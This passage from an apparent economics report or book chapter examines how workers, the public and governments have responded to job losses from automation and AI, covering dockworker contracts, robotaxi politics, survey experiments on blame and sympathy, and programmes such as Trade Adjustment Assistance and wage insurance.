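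The croppers fit the pattern of concentrated losses well, since they had a lot to lose and knew who they were. But the Combination Acts banned unions and strikes, so they had no lawful way to make mill owners negotiate. The state backed the owners by making frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, sending thousands of soldiers, and hanging 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised their rates for a while. The croppers received no compensation and eventually lost their trade, while mill owners and buyers of cloth got the savings.

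### West Coast dockworkers sell their work rules

Dockworkers, known in the United States as longshoremen, had bargaining power that the croppers lacked. In 1960 their union on the Pacific coast could close the ports there, and its rules limited how employers loaded and unloaded ships. The agreement it made with the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), the employers' group, was close to a sale of those rules.

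PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". Longshoremen would no longer handle the same cargo several times just to preserve work. In return, the employers agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million already set aside, for a total of $29 million.

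Part of the fund guaranteed minimum pay if the new methods left men short of work. Another part paid for benefits such as early retirement, which the two sides could make compulsory. The guarantee did not apply if hours fell because a weak economy had reduced cargo, so someone had to decide whether the economy or the new methods had caused a shortage of work. Benefits would shrink if the money ran out. The employers could also deduct up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an unauthorised stoppage, which gave the union a strong reason to keep its members at work.

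A veto can lead a firm to actually pay the compensation that is only hypothetical in the Kaldor–Hicks test. If the insurer's clerks could forbid the software, they would accept anything above the $10 million a year they stood to lose, and the insurer would pay up to the $20 million a year it stood to save. They could settle anywhere between $20,000 and $40,000 a year for each clerk. Without a veto, the insurer could automate without paying the clerks anything.

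The union and employers also limited the fund to longshoremen and clerks who were fully registered in 1960, so nobody inherited their guarantees as they left. Ports increasingly used partially registered "B men", many of them young and Black, according to the historian Sunny Lim. In 1963, 82 of these men in San Francisco lost their jobs, without just cause in Lim's account, and then fought both the union and the employers in court for 17 years. Machines may not have replaced them directly, but the case shows how little the union protected men who weren't fully registered.

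Shipping companies and port employers paid first, though savings from faster loading may have covered the cost. Their customers were more likely to share the cost if the association raised the $5 million through a charge on each ton of cargo rather than a fixed bill to each company.

West Coast ports have since automated more than East Coast ports, and their remaining dockworkers earn a lot. The *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) from PMA, the employers' association, puts average earnings for full-time registered members at $243,000 in 2024. These earnings can't all be attributed to the 1960 agreement, because the union kept its power to strike and has negotiated many contracts since. The average also leaves out people who might have worked on the docks if loading ships still took as many workers.

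### East Coast dockworkers keep more control

In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days. The walkout raised shipping prices and delayed cargo at about three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the workers returned after employers offered a 62% raise over six years, taking the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, but that the two sides gave themselves until January 15 to reach an agreement on automation.

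President-elect Donald Trump also backed the union, writing in December that automation saved nowhere near enough money to justify the harm to American workers (Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*). The ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) calls his support a major boost and reports that nearly 99% of members voted for the final contract.

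The contract, published by the employers' group USMX, bans terminals and container equipment that work with no human involvement, and remotely operated cranes for loading ships. Employers can introduce other new technology only after agreeing on staffing. Local negotiators have 120 days to reach a deal, then a joint committee has 30 days, and if that fails an arbitrator decides. An employer that skips the process must pay $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

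These rules slow automation but don't stop it. When a terminal is serving both ships and trucks, each new semi-automated crane that stacks containers on land must have at least one operator. At some existing terminals, one operator can run several cranes by video. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* concludes that ports would still need fewer workers than with ordinary cranes.

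Employers say that better cranes can create dock work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing them, with an equal increase in hours worked. One terminal is weak evidence for the whole coast because some of its extra cargo may have come from other ports.

The East Coast union also collects "container royalties", which shipping companies have paid since 1960 on cargo that its members no longer pack or unpack because of containers. Two royalties of $1 a ton now top up dockworkers' wages, and others help pay for their health care. Employers used to keep half of the money above a certain tonnage, but the new contract gives all of it to the workers. Labor Notes estimates that this could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. The union takes 10% of royalties in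 dues but only 0.9% of ordinary pay, so its leaders have their own reason to bargain for royalties.

The raise shows how a small group can win a large sum that hardly anyone notices paying. A dockworker on the top rate who works 2,000 hours a year will earn $48,000 more a year by the end of the contract. Fortune counted 45,000 strikers, while FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* says the contract covers 24,000. If all of them got that raise and importers passed on the whole cost, each of about 130 million American households would pay between $9 and $17 a year. The real cost is probably lower, since many dockworkers earn less than the top rate and part of the raise only keeps up with inflation. But this estimate leaves out any savings that ports lose by automating more slowly.

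Competition limits what the union can charge. The Federal Maritime Commission's record of filings, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, lists contract charges of $5.10 a ton in 2014. That year the union and employers cut the charge to 55 cents on Caribbean cargo at several southern ports, presumably because shippers could have taken that cargo elsewhere.

### Drivers stop a robotaxi plan

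A strike by taxi drivers wouldn't stop driverless cars and would probably send passengers to them. But Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed New York State's permission to carry paying passengers without a driver. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow this outside New York City, saying it lacked support, including in the legislature. Waymo had spent about $1.8 million since 2019 lobbying her and state lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026).

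The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, welcomed the decision. Matching Waymo's spending on seven years of lobbying would have cost each member about $64. The drivers may not have been decisive, since legislators had other concerns, including accidents involving driverless cars. But organised drivers seem to have had a similar effect in Massachusetts. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, citing the *Boston Globe*, that the governor dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride services after labour groups, including a union of 70,000 app drivers, opposed it.

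Drivers also had help from Uber. A drivers' group with links to the company cheered Hochul's decision, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says 'Way-No' to Driverless Cabs* (2026). *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) attributes Uber's later support for a union to its rivalry with Waymo. A firm that fears losing customers to a rival's machines can have far more money at stake than any one driver, so some resistance to automation that looks like workers' power is partly competition between businesses.

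New York's drivers gained time but no money. If the legislature changes its mind, they have no fund to fall back on and no guarantee of work. Waymo lost potential business, and passengers went without a service that some wanted. Waymo said thousands of New Yorkers who had used it in other cities had asked for it at home (The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026)). The people who would have cleaned and maintained the cars also lost possible jobs, but they had nobody to speak for them, like most people who miss out on jobs that are never created.

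A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would allow autonomous vehicles but require a human "safety monitor" in each one, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). If the monitors aren't needed for safety, passengers would be paying for unnecessary work, much like the work required by the rules that West Coast dockworkers gave up in 1960. The jobs could also go to people other than the drivers who lose fares.

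### What office workers can bargain with

An insurer normally doesn't need a licence to replace clerks with software, and it can move claims to another office if staff at one office strike. Unions in office work therefore tend to ask for a say in how employers use AI rather than a veto. For example, the British finance union Aegis surveyed its members in the summer of 2026 and planned to approach employers between August and December. Its *AI Starts with Workers* states that the union isn't opposed to innovation and wants the people who will use the technology to have a voice.

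Clerks could have some of the power that dockworkers get from stopping ships if they bargain while the insurer is still testing its software. During testing, the insurer needs experienced staff to process claims, correct mistakes and explain exceptions that nobody has written down. If the clerks refused to help until the insurer agreed on severance pay, a three-month delay would cost it $5 million in lost savings, or $10,000 per clerk. Once the software works without them, the insurer has little reason to pay for their cooperation.

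## How the public and voters respond to automation job losses

Office workers with little bargaining power may still get government help if enough other people support it. Whether they get it depends on who the public blames for the layoffs, whether it sympathises with displaced workers, and how it votes. One of these doesn't necessarily predict the others. For example, a voter can feel sorry for a dismissed claims clerk, blame foreign competition for her layoff, and choose a candidate because of food prices.

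### Sympathy for identified victims

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that people would send many small donations to help a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation, but hardly anyone would donate on hearing that, without a new tax, hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die. Psychologists call this tendency to do more for a particular person the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, the insurer's dismissed clerks should attract more help than the school-leavers it never hires, whether or not the clerks have a better moral claim to it.

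The identifiable victim effect is hard to test because a name and a photograph also give donors information about the victim. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by changing only whether the victim had already been chosen. In its laboratory experiment, participants were more willing to compensate people who lost money if the losers had already been chosen than if they were still to be chosen. In its field experiment, people gave more to a charity if it had already chosen a family from a list than if it would choose one later. Donors didn't learn which family it was in either case.

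Later attempts to reproduce the effect have gone badly. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment on a large scale and found no effect. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, they estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, with a margin of error that extends only to 0.3%. However, their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas those in 2007 gave real money.

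Lee and Feeley's (2016) meta-analysis of earlier experiments had already found an average effect far below the 2007 result. The correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in helping. The replication can't rule out an effect that small. But Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found signs of publication bias, where studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so the true average may be even lower.

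In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another well-known experiment, this time with 2,003 Americans. In the original, people gave more to an identified victim only if there was just one. The new experiment found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*. Even if the original result had held up, the effect would have helped one clerk pictured in the newspaper more than 500 clerks on a list.

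None of these experiments involved layoffs. The 2003 laboratory study is the closest because its victims lost money, but they had no employer to blame and no career to rebuild. The layoff experiments described below varied the cause of the job losses but not whether the workers could be identified. There is therefore little reason to assume that the public has more sympathy for workers who lose their jobs when they can be identified. Those workers may get more help simply because a government can send them payments.

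### Sympathy for displaced workers

Most Americans say they want to help people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) surveyed 2,977 people chosen to resemble the US population. They read a short article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. Some read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs, while others read that machines would take over part of the production.

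Among respondents who read no reason for the job losses, close to three-quarters supported retraining and a similar share supported financial help. When asked who should be responsible for helping the workers, 84% named firms, more than 70% named the government, and nearly two-thirds named the workers themselves. Many people evidently wanted the responsibility shared.

Learning that machines were the cause barely changed any of this. Support for retraining and financial help moved by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of much more than a tenth. People didn't think losing a job to a machine was more unfair than losing one for an unstated reason. But respondents didn't have to pay for the aid they supported, and Ladreit didn't ask how much tax they would pay to fund it.

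### Which causes lead people to demand tariffs

Most people who read about job losses from automation prefer financial help for the workers, but the news also leads some to ask for protection from imports, according to *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020). In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik showed 5,685 Americans a news story about a garment factory. In six versions, the factory was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and only the reason differed. A seventh version mentioned no job losses. Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial assistance or restrict garment imports.

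| Reason for the closure | Share choosing import restrictions | Difference from the story without job losses |
|---|---|---|
| No job losses | 10% | |
| Bad management | 12% | +1 point |
| Automation and other new technology | 16% | +6 points |
| Lower demand for the product | 17% | +7 points |
| Outsourcing to France | 25% | +14 points |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 31% | +21 points |

Some differences don't match the shares exactly because of rounding. In a final version, adding a sentence on labour abuses in developing countries to the Cambodian story barely changed the result.

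A tariff is an odd remedy for automation because, although it might keep the factory's sales up, it would also reward the owner who bought the machines. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people are unwilling to help managers they consider undeserving, which would explain why bad management hardly increased support for tariffs. Bad management was also the only cause of job losses that clearly increased support for financial assistance. If they are right, people did not blame the factory's owners for automation the way they blamed them for bad management.

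The experiment probably exaggerates the trade-off between tariffs and aid, because people could pick only one. In the group that read about no job losses, 68% already chose financial assistance. Someone who wanted both had to drop one, so the figures can't show whether she had lost sympathy for the workers. When Ladreit let people rate each policy separately, aid was more popular than tariffs.

Political loyalty also affected how people responded. Among firm supporters of Hillary Clinton, the automation story raised support for import restrictions only from 7% to 8%. Among firm supporters of Donald Trump, it raised support from 17% to 25%. Stories about outsourcing raised support much more, by 33 points among Trump's supporters and 9 points among Clinton's, which made Clinton's supporters as protectionist as Trump's supporters who had read about no job losses. The participants, whom Di Tella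 and Rodrik recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, were younger and better educated than Americans generally. Since less educated people were more protectionist, support for tariffs among all Americans may have been higher.

Other experiments also suggest that the reported cause of job losses affects which remedy people want. *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (Mutz, 2021) reports two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, that attributed job losses to either trade or automation. The attribution affected people's support for trade, the strength of their negative emotions, and whether they thought tariffs could bring factory jobs back. Even a single job lost to trade heightened white Americans' sense of national superiority.

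Where robots come from may also matter. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that domestic automation shifted people towards redistribution, while foreign-made robots shifted them towards regulation. Support for aid seems less sensitive to how the news presents job losses. In an experiment on General Motors' plant closings with almost 6,000 people, Brutger and Guisinger (2021) found that news framing could shift blame from the company to the government without changing support for helping the workers.

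### Blaming trade and immigrants for automation

Workers may blame the wrong cause for their falling pay because they don't get a news story that explains it. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) argues that American workers threatened by automation direct their anger at immigrants and foreign workers. She took about 2,000 workers' descriptions of their jobs from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, and matched them to estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation, from 0 (they can't) to 1 (they certainly can).

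Workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more hostile to immigration and free trade agreements, after adjustment for education, income, party, nationalism and several other differences. The odds of a more restrictive answer on immigration were about 1.6 times as high in the riskiest occupations as in the safest, and the odds on trade were about 1.4 times as high. If half of the workers in the safest occupations wanted less immigration, for example, the model would predict 61% among otherwise similar workers in the riskiest ones. The equivalent figure for trade would be 58%. There was no clear link between automation risk and views on offshoring, which 70% of people overall wanted the government to discourage.

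The same workers might really be losing out to imports, so Wu looked separately at people in jobs that foreign competition barely affects, such as teachers and waiters. The links with immigration and trade were at least as strong among them.

This is suggestive, but the survey didn't ask workers what had caused their own difficulties. Wu uses their jobs' automation risk and their hostile opinions to infer that they blamed the wrong cause. A waiter may oppose trade because his brother's factory closed, or because he thinks trade is bad for the country. The risk scores are also forecasts, so a high score doesn't mean automation has already harmed anyone in the occupation.

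The results were more mixed among people whose work had already changed. Those still employed in highly automated occupations were no more hostile to immigration and were friendlier to trade, perhaps because automation had made them more productive. Among people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, those from more automated occupations were more hostile to both. This fits the idea that people harmed by automation blame foreigners, but Wu couldn't tell why each person had stopped working.

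When the survey asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

Ladreit's experiment provides more direct evidence of misplaced blame. When the article gave no reason for the layoffs, people who said they had previously lost a job to a robot or to foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and limits on immigration. That difference disappeared when the article named automation as the cause. The result is less certain than her main findings because it concerns only a subgroup, and across the whole sample, naming automation had no significant effect on support for these policies.

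People may also want to restrict foreigners even when they know that machines are responsible. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) argues that Americans like technology too much to oppose it, so they try to protect workers in other ways they expect to raise wages. Supporting a tariff could then be a deliberate substitute for opposing technology rather than a mistake about what caused the job losses. Ladreit reports that an experiment by Wu found that stories about automation had no average effect on support for trade or immigration restrictions, though responses differed by party. The stories did increase demand for limits on companies' use of new technology.

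### Why warnings about automation change few minds

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three studies to test whether people would want different policies if they knew how many jobs automation threatens. Her participants still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, reported that they also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology.

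Ladreit found two likely reasons for this lack of reaction. First, many people think firms are entitled to automate. When the article participants read gave no cause for the layoffs, 35.7% agreed that firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost. Naming automation as the cause increased that share by 4.2 percentage points. Second, participants who read about automation became more worried about American jobs but not about their own.

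An average effect of zero can also hide real changes of opinion if people move in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced these concerns, but it pushed people's policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

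Some researchers do find that fear of automation makes people want more redistribution. *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column in Naked Capitalism by researchers who ran one such experiment, reports that fearful workers wanted higher taxes and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. That experiment concerned workers' fears for their own jobs, whereas Ladreit's article described layoffs at somebody else's company. This distinction can't fully explain the differing results, because Zhang told participants about the risk to their own jobs and their policy preferences still didn't change.

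Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) report in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that most people viewed new technology at work as beneficial and few wanted to delay it. Those who were concerned about the technology wanted to slow it down but showed little extra demand for compensation. A clerk who expects to lose a third of her pay might reasonably prefer keeping her job to relying on a future government to make up the difference.

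Most of these results may not apply to AI. Ladreit finished her survey in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Di Tella and Rodrik's story was about a garment factory. An accountant who felt safe from factory robots in 2022 may feel less safe now, and she could react quite differently to a story about layoffs if she can imagine herself in it.

### Robots and the radical right

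Automation can affect people's votes even if they don't know it has harmed them, as long as they notice that their pay or prospects have worsened and are dissatisfied with the parties in power. This may be why studies of elections find effects where experiments that give people information about automation find none.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated how exposed individual European voters were to robots. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because robots might already have changed those. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would look almost unaffected. They therefore predicted which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market as it was before automation. In simplified form, a person's exposure is

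E = R × Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ

Here R is the pace of robot adoption in the person's country at the time, pⱼ is the predicted chance that someone with their background would work in occupation j, and aⱼ is how easily machines could do that occupation's work. If factory jobs score 0.9 for a and all other jobs score 0.1, a man with a 40% chance of factory work has a sum of 0.42, which makes him three times as exposed as a graduate in the same country and year with a 5% chance and a sum of 0.14.

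People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. PRI (2022), in an article on the research, puts the increase at 2.8 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 4.8%, in elections from 1999 to 2015. That increase is large relative to the baseline, but it means that only about one exposed voter in 36 switched to the radical right. The figure measures the effect of greater exposure, mostly on people who keep their jobs, so it doesn't show how dismissed workers vote. Ladreit notes that exposure also increased support for the radical left, but by significantly less.

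The link between predicted exposure to automation and support for the radical right remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for other reasons for that support, including nativism, traditional values and fear of losing status. Adjusting for these could hide part of automation's effect if automation itself makes people more nativist or anxious about their status. The researchers also found that automation interacted with these other causes. But voters with the same predicted exposure also share an education and a region, so some other change affecting people like them could explain part of the link.

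*Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in counties more exposed to imports, although both had lost comparable amounts of income. A survey experiment pointed to different beliefs about how effective government action would be as the reason. If people think a president can stop imports but not machines, workers displaced by machines have less reason to vote. Large losses then don't turn into political pressure, even when the workers all live in one place.

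### Ordinary winners vote too

Many workers gain a little from new technology, and they may outvote those who lose a lot. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll call the first group ordinary winners, to distinguish them from technology billionaires. The researchers followed the same people in Britain between 1997 and 2017 and measured how much computing and communications equipment each person's industry had. Comparing each person with their earlier self removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as any tendency of lifelong conservatives to work in finance.

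As their industries invested more in digital technology, workers with middling or high levels of education earned more and became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government. Labour was in power until 2010, so until then the last two effects favoured different parties. The researchers also found some evidence that unskilled workers, a smaller group, moved towards right-wing populists when their industries digitalised.

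Small reactions among many winners can cancel out strong reactions among a few losers, even if the winners don't organise or realise that automation raised their pay. Suppose new software raises the pay of 80 people at an insurer and lowers it for 20. If each winner becomes 1 percentage point more likely to vote for the government and each loser 4 points less likely, the government's expected vote doesn't change. If the winners also vote more often and some losers stop voting, the government benefits.

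This weakens the usual assumption that people with diffuse gains stay out of politics, though more for workers who get a noticeable raise than for customers who save a dollar. The British study may understate the reaction against technology because it covers people who remained in the labour market. Investment in computers is also much broader than automation and includes a lot of equipment that didn't replace workers.

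AI could hurt some of the educated office workers who benefited from computers before 2017, such as programmers and accountants, whose occupations are now among the most exposed to language models. If they lose income, governments could lose support from people who are used to voting and have so far had good reason to be content.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was far more prominent in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than automation had been ten years earlier. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and the firm expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

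An issue can dominate a campaign without deciding many votes. If both candidates in a district promise to protect workers from AI, even a voter who cares only about that issue can't use it to choose between them. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

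Transformer also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because campaign groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and any group that mostly supported Democrats in 2026 would have had a good record. Even where AI did change votes, voters may have been concerned about electricity bills or children's use of chatbots rather than layoffs.

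The people who had lost jobs to AI were too few to swing a national election by themselves. If everyone in Goldman's count of 208,000 AI layoffs had voted, they would have made up about 0.2% of an electorate the size of the 2022 midterms', roughly 110 million people. A national effect would have had to come from people who feared for their own jobs, had struggled to find a first one or were angry on others' behalf.

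To find out whether AI layoffs changed votes, researchers could compare how much votes shifted in places with many such layoffs and in otherwise similar places with few. They could also interview the same voters before and after a layoff. Without these comparisons, researchers can learn little about AI's effect from the election result, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

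Politicians may respond to public worry even if it decided few votes in 2026, because they have to guess what voters will care about in the next election. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the 2026 election, although any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

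## Insurance and payments for displaced workers

Any law to help workers who lose their jobs to AI has to define who qualifies. Targeted compensation goes only to people who can show that they lost their jobs to automation, so someone has to establish the cause of each layoff. General insurance avoids this by paying anyone who loses a job, but much of the money goes to people automation didn't affect.

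### Who qualifies

Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 300 of them because of automation, and a government wants to pay $10,000 to each of those 300. Paying all 1,000 would cost $10 million. Paying only the 300 would cost $3 million if investigators made no mistakes. If investigators wrongly reject a third of the valid claims and wrongly accept a tenth of the others, the government will pay 200 people who lost their jobs to automation and 70 who didn't. That costs $2.7 million, but 100 people who lost their jobs to automation get nothing.

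Investigators would probably make many mistakes, since the reasons companies give for layoffs are unreliable. A clerk whose employer lost customers to a rival with cheaper software would find it especially hard to prove her claim, because she would need evidence about a company she never worked for.

Targeting aid by the cause of a layoff can also look unfair, even when investigators identify the cause correctly. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, points out that an AI programme could give a well-paid professional far more than a low-wage worker laid off for some other reason. Leibenluft, a budget official in the Biden administration, would make most help available to all displaced workers and treat AI-specific aid as a supplement.

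Insurance and payments for displaced workers do little for people harmed by automation who can't be individually identified. A school-leaver who would have become a claims clerk can't prove that she lost anything, and general unemployment insurance usually excludes her because she has no work record. Office workers whose pay falls slightly because of extra competition haven't lost a job. Training open to everyone could help the school-leaver, though it wouldn't give her the job she missed.

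### Four kinds of help

Unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost a job and are looking for another. American states run their own programs, and benefits vary considerably. Most states stop paying after 26 weeks. The average benefit is about $5,000 a quarter, a third of what the insurer's clerks used to earn. Payments stop when a clerk finds work, even if her new job pays $20,000 a year less than her old one.

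Severance pay is money an employer gives a worker on dismissal. American federal law doesn't require it. Half a year's pay for each of the 500 clerks would cost the insurer $15 million, which the software saves it in nine months. A clerk would keep her $30,000 even if she started a new job the next day, so severance wouldn't discourage her from working. But a colleague who never worked again would also get only $30,000.

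Retraining is meant to raise what a displaced worker can earn. The government usually pays for the course, and the trainee gives up the wages she could have earned while taking it.

Wage insurance covers part of the gap between a worker's old pay and her new pay. The yearly payment is

s = φ(w₀ − w)

where w₀ is her old wage, w is her new wage and φ is the share of the gap that the scheme covers. If φ is one half, a clerk who falls from $60,000 to $40,000 receives

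0.5 × ($60,000 − $40,000) = $10,000

a year, which brings her income to $50,000. A new job that pays $1,000 less costs her only $500 while the insurance lasts, so she has more reason to accept a lower-paid job quickly. The school-leaver gets nothing, because she has no old wage to compare with.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The main test of targeting aid by the cause of job loss is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which the United States ran from 1962 to 2022 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor. An investigator decided whether imports had reduced the plant's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or the plant supplied or bought from an affected firm. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone dismissed from the plant during the relevant period could claim. The program paid for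 training and for extended unemployment benefits, for up to three years in later versions.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigators had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, often at the same plant, and an automation scheme would face much the same problem. Approval also depended heavily on how strictly officials applied the rules. According to Leibenluft, they approved none of the 26 petitions filed in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and about 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in the next two years as the Reagan administration became stricter.

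Most of the people Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was meant for never received it. Chinese competition may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. TAA's total spending was low, although it spent a lot on each worker. Between 2009 and 2022, it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, or about $27,000 each.

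Evaluations differ on whether TAA helped the people it reached. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated that the scheme left society $53,802 worse off per participant. Participants had spent time out of work while training, and after four years they still earned slightly less than similar unemployed workers.

Benjamin Hyman reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, using 20 years of data. Some investigators approved many more petitions than their colleagues did for the same industry, so workers' chances of getting help depended partly on who handled their case. Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short.

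Hyman's estimate of training's effect is probably more reliable, because Mathematica's comparison group may have differed from the trained workers in ways that its data didn't show. Mathematica also followed workers for only four years, just as the trained workers were catching up, and its study period included the Great Recession. But Hyman measured the effect only for workers whose claims could have gone either way depending on the investigator, and workers with clear-cut claims may have gained more or less.

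Compensation also seems to have reduced the political reaction to trade. Leibenluft cites research by Yotam Margalit, who found that in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had rejected more applications for assistance.

### Wage insurance for workers over 50

From 2009, displaced workers who qualified for TAA and were at least 50 could choose wage insurance instead of training. It paid up to half of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000. The clerk who had earned $60,000 would reach the maximum after one year. Over two years she would lose $40,000 in pay and get $10,000 back.

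Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, measured the scheme's effects by comparing people who lost their jobs when they were just over the age limit of 50 with people who were just under it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from their access to wage insurance. For the comparison, they linked TAA petitions to the earnings records of 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

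However, it also becomes easier to qualify for disability insurance at 50, which leads some people to stop working. Hyman and colleagues therefore made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected. Those workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. If employment just above the age limit were 5 points higher at approved plants and 3 points lower at rejected ones, the estimated effect of wage insurance would be 8 points.

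Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years after displacement. The difference disappeared after four years, by which time eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments. They earned more mainly because they found work about three months sooner. They were no more likely to change industry, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that they accepted lower wages.

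Wage insurance appears to have paid for itself. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, while the government saved $10,818 through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. That saving could have been 70% smaller and still covered the cost. Slightly over half of it came from lower spending on unemployment benefits, which TAA participants could draw for much longer than most people. A national scheme would save less on benefits because they would stop after 26 weeks. But the extra tax revenue alone was roughly $5,000 per worker, more than the scheme cost.

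A larger scheme might not do as well. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so they could find jobs sooner without much effect on anyone else. If millions of workers had wage insurance, some might take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would replace part of the lost pay.

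Results abroad were less encouraging. A Canadian experiment paid workers 75% of the gap between their old and new wages but had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Germany required workers to apply before starting their new job, and few took part.

### Retraining people whose jobs are at risk

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. Wage insurance may suit older workers better because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills.

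Federal training programmes have less success with older participants. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines people who trained under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law. By its measure, the rate of successful retraining fell from 0.75 among 15- to 19-year-olds to 0.50 by age 60, mainly because older workers' wages grew less after training. Some of that difference has little to do with training, since teenagers' pay tends to rise quickly anyway.

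Older workers are also more likely to stop working altogether. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), an analysis of a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers, counted people who had claimed unemployment benefits or worked since losing their jobs but were no longer in the labour force. They made up about 4% of displaced workers aged 20 to 34 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67. Some of the older group presumably chose to retire.

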